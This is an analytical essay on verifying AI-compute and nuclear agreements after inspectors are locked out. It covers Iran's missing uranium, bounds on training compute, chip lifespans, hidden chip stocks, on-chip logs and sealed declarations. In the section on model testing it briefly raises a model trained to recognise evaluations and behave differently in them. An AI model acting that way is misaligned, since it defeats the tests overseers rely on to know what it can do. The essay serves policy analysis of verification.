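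The state might say that most of the remaining time went on inference. Inspectors could check this if the state had kept the users' requests and the model's answers. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping them would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of the inference. But the requests may contain medical or other private information, so one safeguard they suggest is deleting the data after a short period, perhaps a few days. Deletion would do little harm while inspectors were visiting regularly, but after a gap of 180 days, a state that had followed the rules would have almost none of this data left to show them.

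Deleting checkpoints would do similar damage. Developers may discard old ones just to save space, but without them inspectors cannot match a finished model to its history. Inspectors in North Korea had a similar problem when they still had all the reactor's fuel rods but could no longer tell where in the reactor each had been.

People may remember training runs that are missing from the records. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Inspectors could interview such people separately about their work and compare their answers with the logs. But South Africa's nuclear staff kept to a false story as instructed, and a state planning a secret run could keep the team small. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people may know about any given run.

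### What testing a model can show

Inspectors could also test the models the state presented. If a model could do things that no declared run should have made possible, that would be strong evidence of an undeclared run, just as a particle of uranium enriched to 60% is evidence against a state that has declared nothing above 5%. But finding only weak models wouldn't rule out an undeclared run, because the state might not have presented its strongest model.

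Inspectors can learn only part of what they need from testing a model, even when they have it in front of them. A state might train the model to recognise tests and behave differently in them, though Baker and colleagues think recognising a test may be difficult. The behaviour seen in a test can also have several causes. If a model helps with something dangerous, inspectors may not be able to tell whether its safeguards were poor from the start or somebody removed them by further training during the gap.

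Inspectors also cannot use a model's abilities to estimate very precisely how many FLOP its training took. Scher and colleagues note that developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing. A model that matched the best models of two years earlier might have needed far less computing to train than they did.

Inspectors would also have to know that the model they were testing was the one the state was using. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected area of the chip that can confirm that the tested model and the one in use have the same weights and code. They add that present chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. This check would cover only that one model, and the state could keep a copy of a better one on a storage device anywhere.

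### The most a state could have trained

If logs and tests leave the question open, the monitor can still calculate a limit, as inspectors do for an enrichment plant that has run unobserved:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

For 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, with 15.6 million seconds in 180 days, the sum is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 15.6 million ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The gap would therefore have left room for more than 100 runs of that size. Both models were somewhat behind the leaders even then, and the largest runs have probably used far more, though good estimates for those are scarce because their developers publish little.

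A utilisation of 40% is a reasonable guess, but a monitor looking for an upper limit should assume a higher figure. Baker and colleagues write that developers commonly achieve about 50% in training, and that AI chips can reach around 90% on some kinds of work. The type of chip matters as much, since Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, is about 2.25 times as fast in the same 16-bit arithmetic.

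| 100,000 chips for 180 days | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation | 90% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| B200 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

Both chips work about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so all these figures could double. An agreement would have to specify which kind of operation it counts.

How useful the limit is depends on what the agreement forbids. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The next table shows how soon 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach each level. It includes 10^26 FLOP, the level above which the United States required developers to report training runs from October 2023 until January 2025.

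| Threshold (FLOP) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 289 days |

With a ceiling of 10^27, a sound chip count would be enough for the monitor to tell the other parties that the state could not have broken the agreement with its declared H100s in 180 days, even if the monitor had no logs. This conclusion would not hold if the chips were B200s, which would reach 10^27 in about 129 days, or if the state had continued a run that was already well advanced when the gap began.

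A lockout of one working day would be long enough to violate a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues, who propose that ceiling, also propose one of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which the same chips would reach in about 42 minutes. With limits this low, the calculation can't rule out a violation, and the monitor would depend entirely on logs and sensors that had kept working.

The calculation assumes that all the chips worked on one model, which slow connections between sites might have prevented. Scher and Thiergart warn against relying on slow connections as a barrier, since developers are getting better at training across separate sites. The state might also have rewired the network during the gap.

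### How doubt about chips spreads

The calculation starts with the chip count, so any doubt about the count also casts doubt on the record of training. In the earlier example, where a state claimed that 10,000 chips had failed, 6,700 of them might have been running somewhere else. In 180 days at 40% utilisation, 6,700 H100s could do about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is four times the 10^25 ceiling in one of the proposals.

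Undeclared chips have a larger effect because nobody knows how many there are. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. On the same assumptions, those chips could do between 1.8 × 10^27 and 1 × 10^28 FLOP in 180 days. Better logs from the declared data centers would not narrow that range.

Doubt about the chip count casts doubt on the record of training runs, but not the reverse. Inspectors can count 100,000 chips without knowing what the chips were doing. A monitor that had to choose which record to re-establish first would therefore do better to start with the chips, even though the agreement is about the runs.

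The monitor would also have to be careful about how it reported a reassuring result. Suppose it has announced that 100,000 H100s could not have reached 10^27 FLOP during the 180 days, and then finds signs that the state has 50,000 undeclared B200s. If the two groups could work on one model, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 136 days. The monitor would have to withdraw its finding, even though nothing about the declared chips had changed.

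## How long the uncertainty lasts

The doubt left by a gap in monitoring can end when somebody finds the missing item. If the monitor found the 50,000 undeclared chips, for example, it would at least know how many there were. The doubt can also end because the item wears out, because something larger makes it unimportant, or because the parties agree to drop the question.

Uranium decays too slowly for the uncertainty about hidden material to end on its own. U-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a kilogram hidden today will have lost about a tenth of a milligram in a century. The cylinders that Iran may have moved in 2003 or 2004 are still missing more than twenty years later, and their contents will have barely changed. Rauf writes that, with full cooperation, the IAEA could find Iran's declarations both correct and complete for the first time since 2002. But he also thinks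 concerns might persist even after inspectors return to the bombed plants.

The other endings have all occurred in nuclear cases. South Africa came closest to the first, because the agency could account for most of the material. New production eventually made North Korea's missing plutonium unimportant, and governments set aside Iran's past weapons research in 2015.

For AI chips, Scher and colleagues give a timetable for the first ending. Their plan would put clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 would take up to two years, and they don't expect to register single chips at all. Nobody has tried this, and it relies on each country's own authorities to search for chips, which those same authorities might have hidden during a lockout.

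### How long a hidden chip stays useful

Chips wear out, but published estimates of how long they last range from one year to ten. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, is at the short end, reporting that technical analyses have converged on one to three years. It also cites an unnamed Google architect who gave chips in heavy use three years at most.

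GPUs at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, have exceeded that maximum. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), they do intensive work for five to six years, running 85% to 94% of the time, and then move to lighter work for several more. This is better evidence than an anonymous estimate, though it doesn't include the number of chips that failed.

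David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, puts the chip failure rate at about 9% a year in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025). If the rate stayed constant, 62% of a hidden stock would still work after five years and 39% after ten. Half would have failed after a little over seven years. A state could make the stock last longer by leaving some of the chips switched off, since heat and strain cause much of the damage.

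Companies often retire chips that still work. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that data centers replace many of their GPUs about every three years. By March 2026, second-hand prices had fallen 84% for Nvidia's A100, to $1,900, and 99.4% for the older V100, to $60. The project ran a 70-billion-parameter language model on $60 GPUs.

CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a chip loses its value once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for. Investors disagree about whether technology companies exaggerate how long their chips last. Michael Burry estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro called such fears overstated, according to Fortune (2025). A state that hid chips to train a forbidden model would have no reason to stop using them when they became unprofitable, so a monitor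 shouldn't write off missing chips based on the lifespans companies use in their accounts.

Old chips eventually drop out of the most advanced work. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its day. For five designs since the V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. By that median, the H100 would stop being used for top-ten models around the end of 2026, though it could still train smaller models for years.

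The monitor's records also go out of date as equipment is replaced. START, the 1991 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in December 2009, and its successor took effect only in February 2011. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, Woolf (2011) expected the old inspection data to remain useful for as long as the two sides kept the same weapons in service, which for missiles can mean decades. If a data center replaces its chips every three years, a registry that hasn't been updated for three years mostly lists chips that have gone elsewhere.

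### A hidden stock as a share of the largest cluster

A hidden stock can become unimportant well before it wears out, because everybody else keeps building. Suppose it equals 10% of the leading AI cluster when the gap ends, and doesn't grow afterwards:

share after t years = 10% ÷ (yearly growth of the leading cluster)ᵗ

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 2.5 times a year. At that rate the stock would fall from 10% of the leading cluster to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two.

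Newer estimates of growth are mostly higher. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

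| If the yardstick grows like | Growth per year | Hidden 10% after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | 3× | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Largest single site, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI's compute, 2024–2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 0.6% |

The choice of trend makes little difference to the conclusion, but in practice the capacity of the largest site grows in jumps. Under the plans Epoch AI listed in June 2026, Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Tennessee, would set the record that July with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and no larger site would open until October 2027. A hidden stock of 110,000 would stay at 10% of the record for fifteen months. Its share would then fall to 5.5%, and to 3% in January 2028 if Meta's Hyperion site opened on time.

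In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's Horinger site comes to 7% of Colossus 2, so a stock equal to 10% of Colossus 2 would be larger than Horinger. At 1.5 kW per chip, 110,000 H100s would need about 165 MW. A state would find that hard to hide in one building, so analysts might find the chips and end the doubt before growth made them unimportant.

The share shrinks only if the hidden stock has stopped growing. Epoch AI's median estimates put the compute smuggled into China at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with 480,000 arriving that year. Subtracting medians is only approximate, but these figures suggest that the smuggled stock more than tripled while the world's stock tripled, so its share was not shrinking. The two years in the table start when the monitor stops the inflow, which could be long after inspectors return.

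### The same chips against a fixed capability

Some people worry less about who is ahead than about whether anyone can build a model with a particular dangerous ability, so the size of the leading cluster doesn't matter to them. Scher and colleagues lean towards this view and write that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year, so after two years the same chips could train such a model in about a ninth of the time. The figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Across that range, the compute needed would fall by a factor of between about 3 and 28 over two years.

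The 6,700 H100s that a state might have hidden behind false reports of failure could do about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 180 days. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. The chips can't do that in 180 days, but they will be able to once better methods reduce the requirement to about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Compute needed falls each year by | Gain from the same chips after two years | Gain if 9% of chips fail each year | Wait until 180 days is enough |
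|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× (halves every 14 months) | 3.3× | 2.7× | 18 months |
| 3× | 9× | 7.5× | 10 months |
| 5.3× (halves every 5 months) | 28× | 23× | 6 months |

The waits in the last column ignore chip failures, which would lengthen them only slightly at any of these rates. If 9% of chips fail each year, an efficiency improvement of about 10% a year makes up for the losses. Failures would outweigh efficiency gains only if the short-life estimates were right and nearly all the chips failed within three years.

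The same 6,700 chips amount to 0.6% of Colossus 2. A government worried about its rival's relative lead could ignore them today, but one worried about this particular ability would have more reason to worry each month. The relative calculation needs no adjustment for efficiency as long as both sides use similar methods, because the gains cancel out.

Past average rates of progress may not apply to a particular hidden stock of chips. Some methods depend on features that older chips lack, and a state might not learn of improvements that other countries' companies keep secret. Progress can also come suddenly. Ho and colleagues, cited by Scher and colleagues, estimate that the transformer (the design behind today's language models) alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress. After another advance like that, a remainder of chips that inspectors had reasonably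 ignored could matter immediately.

Scher and colleagues want to ban some AI research partly because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that compute keeps falling threefold a year, the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop below two after two years, and eventually to the level of ordinary consumer computers. Under the ban, the uncertainty left by a monitoring gap would grow more slowly, but the monitor would also have to verify what researchers were working on.

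### Weights after the chips have gone

Inspectors can resolve doubt about a missing chip by finding it. Finding a copy of a secret model would prove that someone had trained it, but would not rule out other copies. The weights can also be kept indefinitely, because anyone who has the file can copy it to a new disk before the old one fails. Doubt about an undeclared training run can therefore outlast all the chips used in it.

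That leaves the possibility that newer models overtake the secretly trained one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has the clearest measure of how fast this happens. In October 2026 the best open-weight model (one with published weights) matched the cyber skills that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. If a state had secretly trained a model equal to the best closed ones, anyone might be able to download something comparable about half a year later. The estimate covers only cyber skills, and the lag could be longer in other fields.

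When newer models overtake an old one, its owner loses an advantage, but the old model keeps its abilities. A model that could help somebody break into a power grid in March can still do so in October if nobody has fixed the flaws it exploits. The owner can also train the old model further, or run it with less compute as software improves. The world's compute grew 2.6 times in one year, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of that work.

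### How much doubt governments will tolerate

Governments can seldom wait until a doubt has disappeared, so they have to decide how much doubt they can accept. The United States argued about this throughout its arms talks with the Soviet Union.

Woolf writes that American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration replaced this standard with "effective verification". It also wanted to detect violations that carried no military risk, because the United States would be harmed politically if the Soviet Union were seen to break treaties at will.

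Allan Krass defended the more tolerant standard in a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. He argued that a system designed to catch every violation becomes overloaded with ambiguities and suspicions, and so undermines the confidence it should build. More evidence won't necessarily help, because governments tend to interpret it in light of what they already believe. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all reported excellent Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements on long-range weapons, but the Reagan administration rejected that verdict on the same evidence.

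The two standards differed less in practice than in argument. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's negotiators, told senators in 1988 that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union couldn't deploy a militarily meaningful force undetected.

Critics of the tolerant standard doubted that detection would be enough. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, held that Soviet violations had not been deterred and had often been militarily significant, citing the SS-25 missile. Woolf reports that many analysts expected the United States to do nothing even about violations it had detected, because it would lack either the weapons or the political will to respond. If they were right, detecting a violation "in time to respond" would be of little use.

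A more dangerous possibility is that a rival won't wait for detection. In October 2002 President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof of an Iraqi bomb, because the proof might come as a mushroom cloud. The best argument for this view is that waiting is reasonable only for a country that would survive being wrong. This reasoning can lead a country to attack over an unresolved doubt, even if no violation has occurred.

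Scher and colleagues make a related argument about AI. They expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They write that without mutual confidence, suspicion alone could cause the agreement to collapse. They also think that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, which would leave nobody to respond.

Recent wars support the claim that doubt is dangerous, but they don't show that better monitoring prevents attacks. Shortly before the 2003 invasion, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had so far found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and asked for more time. The United States invaded anyway. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, inspectors had just verified nearly all of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. Iran's known capabilities probably mattered at least as much as anything it might have been hiding.

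The opposite case is the Moscow Treaty of 2002, in which the United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed warheads but included no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading the terms, since both had already announced the cuts. Rumsfeld accepted a doubt that Reagan's officials would have found intolerable, mainly because he no longer regarded Russia as the threat that determined the size of American forces.

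Krass observed that the tolerant standard depended on a military doctrine, which held that small changes don't matter when both sides already have huge arsenals. The standard doesn't carry over well to Iran, where the first bomb would matter most. An AI agreement could resemble either case. If the parties mainly fear falling behind, they can reasonably tolerate a hidden 10% that shrinks to 1.6% in two years, as they could a few extra warheads. If they fear one particular capability, the hidden share is more like the first bomb, except that the amount of computing needed keeps falling. If efficiency triples each year, a monitor that could tolerate 5,000 missing chips today would have to lower the limit to about 560 after two years, and a shortfall it had already accepted might then be too large.

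## Arrangements that limit the damage of a gap

If governments have to lower their tolerance for doubt each year, they have more reason to keep a gap in monitoring from creating doubt. No arrangement can force a state to admit inspectors, but some can keep part of the record going while inspectors are away, and others limit what the state could do in the meantime. Most require the state to leave some piece of equipment alone.

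### Recorders and sealed declarations

The simplest arrangement leaves the monitor's instruments running while the host state keeps the data, as Iran did from February 2021 until it removed the cameras in June 2022. If the state later hands over the recordings intact, the record is as good as if inspectors had collected it. A hostile government may find this easier to accept than visits. But the state decides whether the monitor sees the recordings, so it can use them to bargain.

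Two precautions make tampering easier to detect. The instrument can encrypt its recordings so that only the monitor can read them. The state can still destroy them but cannot pick out the embarrassing parts. The instrument can also calculate each record's hash partly from the previous one, so that deleting an hour of recordings breaks the chain of hashes. If the instrument sends its latest hash abroad once a day, the monitor can later check that the recordings it receives are the originals. The message would be a few dozen bytes long and reveal nothing about the plant.

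A state can commit itself to its own declaration in a similar way. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose that a state declare all its sites and assets at the start but reveal the sensitive details one step at a time, as diplomacy advances, and they apply this to North Korea. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, had earlier suggested the idea for warheads, because most states are reluctant to make baseline declarations.

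In outline, the state writes an entry for each site, adds a long random number and gives the monitor a hash of the two together. Without the random number, the monitor could hash guessed entries until one matched. To reveal a site, the state hands over the entry and the number, and the monitor checks that they produce the hash it already holds.

If Iran had lodged a list of its uranium cylinders and their locations, sealed as hashes, in June 2025, returning inspectors could have compared its explanation with a list it wrote before it knew what they would find. An attacker who stole the hashes would have learned at most the number of entries. The list could still have been false or incomplete, since sealing a declaration only stops a state from changing it later. Iran would also have needed to lodge a new list whenever it moved a cylinder.

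UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a version that needs no inspectors. A state that has promised to limit its missiles would periodically open silos it has declared empty to satellite view, with a public random number generator choosing which ones. If the state declares 20 silos empty, four of them secretly hold missiles, and the generator picks five, the chance of exposing at least one missile is 72%. The method suits silos because they can't move and satellites can see into them, whereas uranium cylinders and chips are usually indoors.

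### Independent sources

A monitor with several sources may keep part of the record when a state cuts one off. In October 2026, sixteen months after inspectors last entered the bombed plants, Grossi could still report no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild them, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The agency watches the plants through commercial satellite images and also uses intelligence from member states, as Rauf describes, but it has not learned from either source where the cylinders are.

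Monitoring methods that work independently against one kind of cheating may fail together when a state locks inspectors out. Baker and colleagues call their six layers of AI verification largely independent, but the on-chip logs, network taps and power sensors would all be inside the state's buildings, where one order could disconnect them. Interviews would stop with the visits. Only whistleblowers and foreign intelligence would be sure to continue. If each layer independently had an even chance of exposing a violation, six layers would expose it 98% of the time and two would expose it 75% of the time.

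The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues tries to protect these last two sources. It forbids parties from interfering with each other's satellites and other national means of observation or deliberately hiding things from them, and it offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A state that had already broken its promise to admit inspectors might break these too.

### Frequent inventories

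A recent inventory gives returning inspectors a better starting point. The agency aimed to check Iran's high enriched uranium every month, and when the bombing began it had to estimate only 8 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched to 60%.

For chips, Scher and colleagues would require a first register within 120 days and an update at least every 90 days. Suppose a 180-day lockout began just before an update was due, and nothing else had recorded chip movements since the last one. Inspectors would have to account for about 270 days. Monthly updates would cut that to about 210 days, and yearly updates would raise it to 545. The register is only the state's declaration, but inspectors could test it with little effort by sampling.

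The draft also counts broken chips as working until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction, and it bars states from destroying them unobserved. In the earlier example, a state claimed that 10,000 chips had failed during a lockout, when 6,700 of them were running elsewhere. Under this rule, the state would have to produce all 10,000 dead chips and would be 6,700 short, so inspectors would not need to argue about plausible failure rates.

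### Logs that chips keep

AI chips could record their own work during a lockout. A chip with secure boot, a feature that lets it start only approved software, could log traces of each job and sign them with its secret key. Inspectors would collect the logs afterwards and look for missing time. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually verify claims with the smallest margins of error. But anyone who extracted a chip's key could forge its log, and undeclared chips would give inspectors no log. An empty log could mean the chip was off or somebody had disabled the logging, so inspectors would also want a power meter to tell which.

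Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip and saves snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the work the operator declared. The enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering, so a state that tried to disable the monitoring would lose the chip, and inspectors could count the loss.

Logs kept only in a data center can be destroyed with it, so operators could send encrypted copies to a custodian in a third country. Deciding who can open them is difficult. If opening them requires half a key from the host state and half from the monitor, the state can withhold its half, leaving the monitor no better off than the IAEA was with Iran's recordings. If the monitor and the custodian can open the logs without the state, the state has to trust them with its developers' secrets. The state can also cut the connection, after which the custodian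 would receive no more logs.

Much of the technology for AI is years from use between rival states:

| Technology | Readiness | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Could start with little preparation | Baker and colleagues, 2025 |
| Sealed declarations | Open-source cryptographic tools exist | UNIDIR, 2025 |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then fitting | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 |
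| On-chip mechanisms that resist a state cheating in secret | Two to five years, with weaker versions in months | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
| Network taps and power sensors | Probably possible to circumvent until research advances | Baker and colleagues, 2025 |

The estimate of two to five years comes from a 2024 study, and Scher and colleagues kept it a year later because they knew of no significant progress. The public evidence from 2026 is modest, since the tests that detected training from power readings used at most eight chips.

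### Switching chips off

Scher and colleagues also propose that if the technical body decides its methods can't give enough assurance about some chips, the state must power them off, and inspectors or approved instruments must keep checking that they stay off. Checking that chips are off is much easier than checking what running chips are computing, because a hall of powered-off chips draws little power and inspectors could seal its circuit breakers. Scher and colleagues expect that until remote monitoring matures, chips will have to be either constantly monitored on site or powered off.

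The rule works better when a sensor breaks than when a state locks inspectors out. A state that has expelled the inspectors can't show them that its chips are off, and may not want to. Satellite images could show that the cooling fans had stopped at some large sites, but not at smaller ones.

In a lockout, the shutdown would have to happen without the state's help. Scher and colleagues mention a way to do this, though their draft doesn't adopt it. Manufacturers would build a lock into every new chip that stops it from running without regular approval from several countries. If each approval lasted 30 days, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do about 10^26 FLOP after the last approval, however long the lockout went on. Without the lock, they could do six times as much in 180 days.

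The drawback is that any country able to withhold approval could shut down another's AI services for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would protect the host state from a single hostile government. But a shutdown order has to reach the chip, and a state that has locked out inspectors can disconnect the chip from the network. The locks would still work in that case only if chips stop by default when they receive no approval, and that design gives outsiders the most power over the host state.

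### Monitoring data as a list of targets

An attacker can learn from monitoring data what exists, where it is and, after a strike, what survived. A state that has been struck therefore has reason to stop supplying that data. Iran has alleged that the inspections serve its attackers, and its ambassador, Najafi, told the board in November 2026 that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

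Scher and colleagues' draft would strengthen the objection. Its register would give the location and equipment of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and its technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China unfiltered. Another article permits military action against chips as a last resort, where there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, and under it the other parties are asked not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrated chips being easier to disable, because the threat should deter cheating, but a government that feared a false accusation would see this as a disadvantage.

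Monitoring data would help an attacker more if the target can be moved. The world knew about Natanz and Fordow long before 2025, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Keeping these locations secret would protect very little, although interior plans are still sensitive. For a uranium cylinder or a few hundred chips, monitoring data might be the attacker's only way to find the target.

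The state could report only totals, which wouldn't reveal where to aim an attack, but inspectors can't check totals without seeing the items. Inspectors could choose cylinders from their old records and ask the state to bring them to a neutral building. For uranium measured before the gap, this would work almost as well as visiting the store, because it hardly matters where a cylinder has been if it matches its record. It wouldn't help inspectors verify that the state had declared everything, because that depends on looking in places the state didn't choose.

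Delaying the release of monitoring data protects items that move, such as cylinders, because an old location is useless once the item has gone. But a state may need less than a month to convert high enriched uranium or finish a large training run, so data released after six months would fill the gap in the record but come too late to prevent either. Sealed declarations are probably the best compromise, because the state commits to its account at the time and reveals it later.

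Confidential handling answers less of the objection, because the agency still reports to a board on which an attacker may sit, and the state can't check what happens to the data the agency doesn't report. Baker and colleagues favour confidential analysis, in which a device could examine the data and release only a result. That would reveal much less, but both sides would have to trust the device, and the technology isn't ready.

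A pledge not to attack monitored sites would answer the objection if the state believed it. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992 under such a pledge, though each also has nuclear weapons to deter the other. Rauf points out that in Iran's case, the guarantee and the verification each depended on the other coming first. Iran reportedly wanted a guarantee before it would cooperate fully, while the parties to the 2015 deal could give a credible one only after the IAEA had accounted for Iran's material. Israel, which began the June 2025 attacks, was never a party to that deal.

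The threats were real. US aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island on 17 November 2026, the day before Grossi again urged gradual steps, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran would have had little reason to trust any pledge from Washington. Sealed lists and neutral inspection points would require less trust, since Iran wouldn't have to reveal its stores.

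### Agreeing in advance how inspectors return

Before a gap occurs, the parties can agree on who will declare what, in which order and by when. Iran's safeguards agreement requires a special report "without delay" but sets no deadline in days. The Cairo understanding came only after the gap had begun, and it set no date for the main report either.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement gives a state accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the agreement's executive council orders a challenge inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The deadlines also depend on the state still answering messages.

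A schedule for returning after a lockout might look like this. The intervals are only illustrative.

| When | Host state | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| First week of the gap | Lodges a sealed list of items and locations | Stores the hashes abroad |
| Every 30 days during the gap | Lodges an updated list | Compares satellite images |
| First day of access | Hands over recorder data | Picks items at random to inspect |
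| First week of access | Reveals the entries for the most sensitive items | Measures high enriched uranium, or counts the newest chips |
| Next two months | Reveals the rest and explains each movement | Recounts the remaining stock, then checks training logs |

The schedule requires the state to commit to its account before inspectors see anything, so that it can't fit the account to what they find. Inspectors start with whatever the state could misuse soonest. A state could ignore the schedule, as Iran abandoned the Cairo understanding. But if the schedule expressly covered armed attack, the state could no longer argue, as Iran does, that its agreement has no provisions for war.

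### What gradual steps would gain

In his November 2026 report, Grossi encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures", which he wrote "could pave the way to normal safeguards implementation", according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A step adds knowledge only if it reduces the amount that could be missing or stops that amount from growing.

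By that test, inspections at Bushehr add little. The plant runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, and a successful visit leaves all 440.9 kg of the 60% uranium unaccounted for. Such visits keep the record of Bushehr's own fuel unbroken, but they can also give an impression of wider progress. In November 2025 Grossi told the board that inspectors "are back in the Islamic Republic of Iran", according to the IAEA. He added that full inspections would need more engagement, but a government that wanted to avoid a confrontation could easily ignore that qualification.

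If Iran's 60% uranium is in 16 cylinders, the fewest that Rauf thinks would hold it, each contains about 16.5 kg of U-235, or two thirds of a significant quantity. Inspectors could then account for more than a bomb's worth by matching two cylinders with their old records, without learning where Iran keeps the others. A written report on the stock would also give them specific claims to test.

A state that can choose the order in which it opens sites to inspectors will probably start with the least revealing ones. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that in November 2026 Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged plants until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. On those terms, inspectors could return to every undamaged facility in Iran without learning more about the missing uranium.
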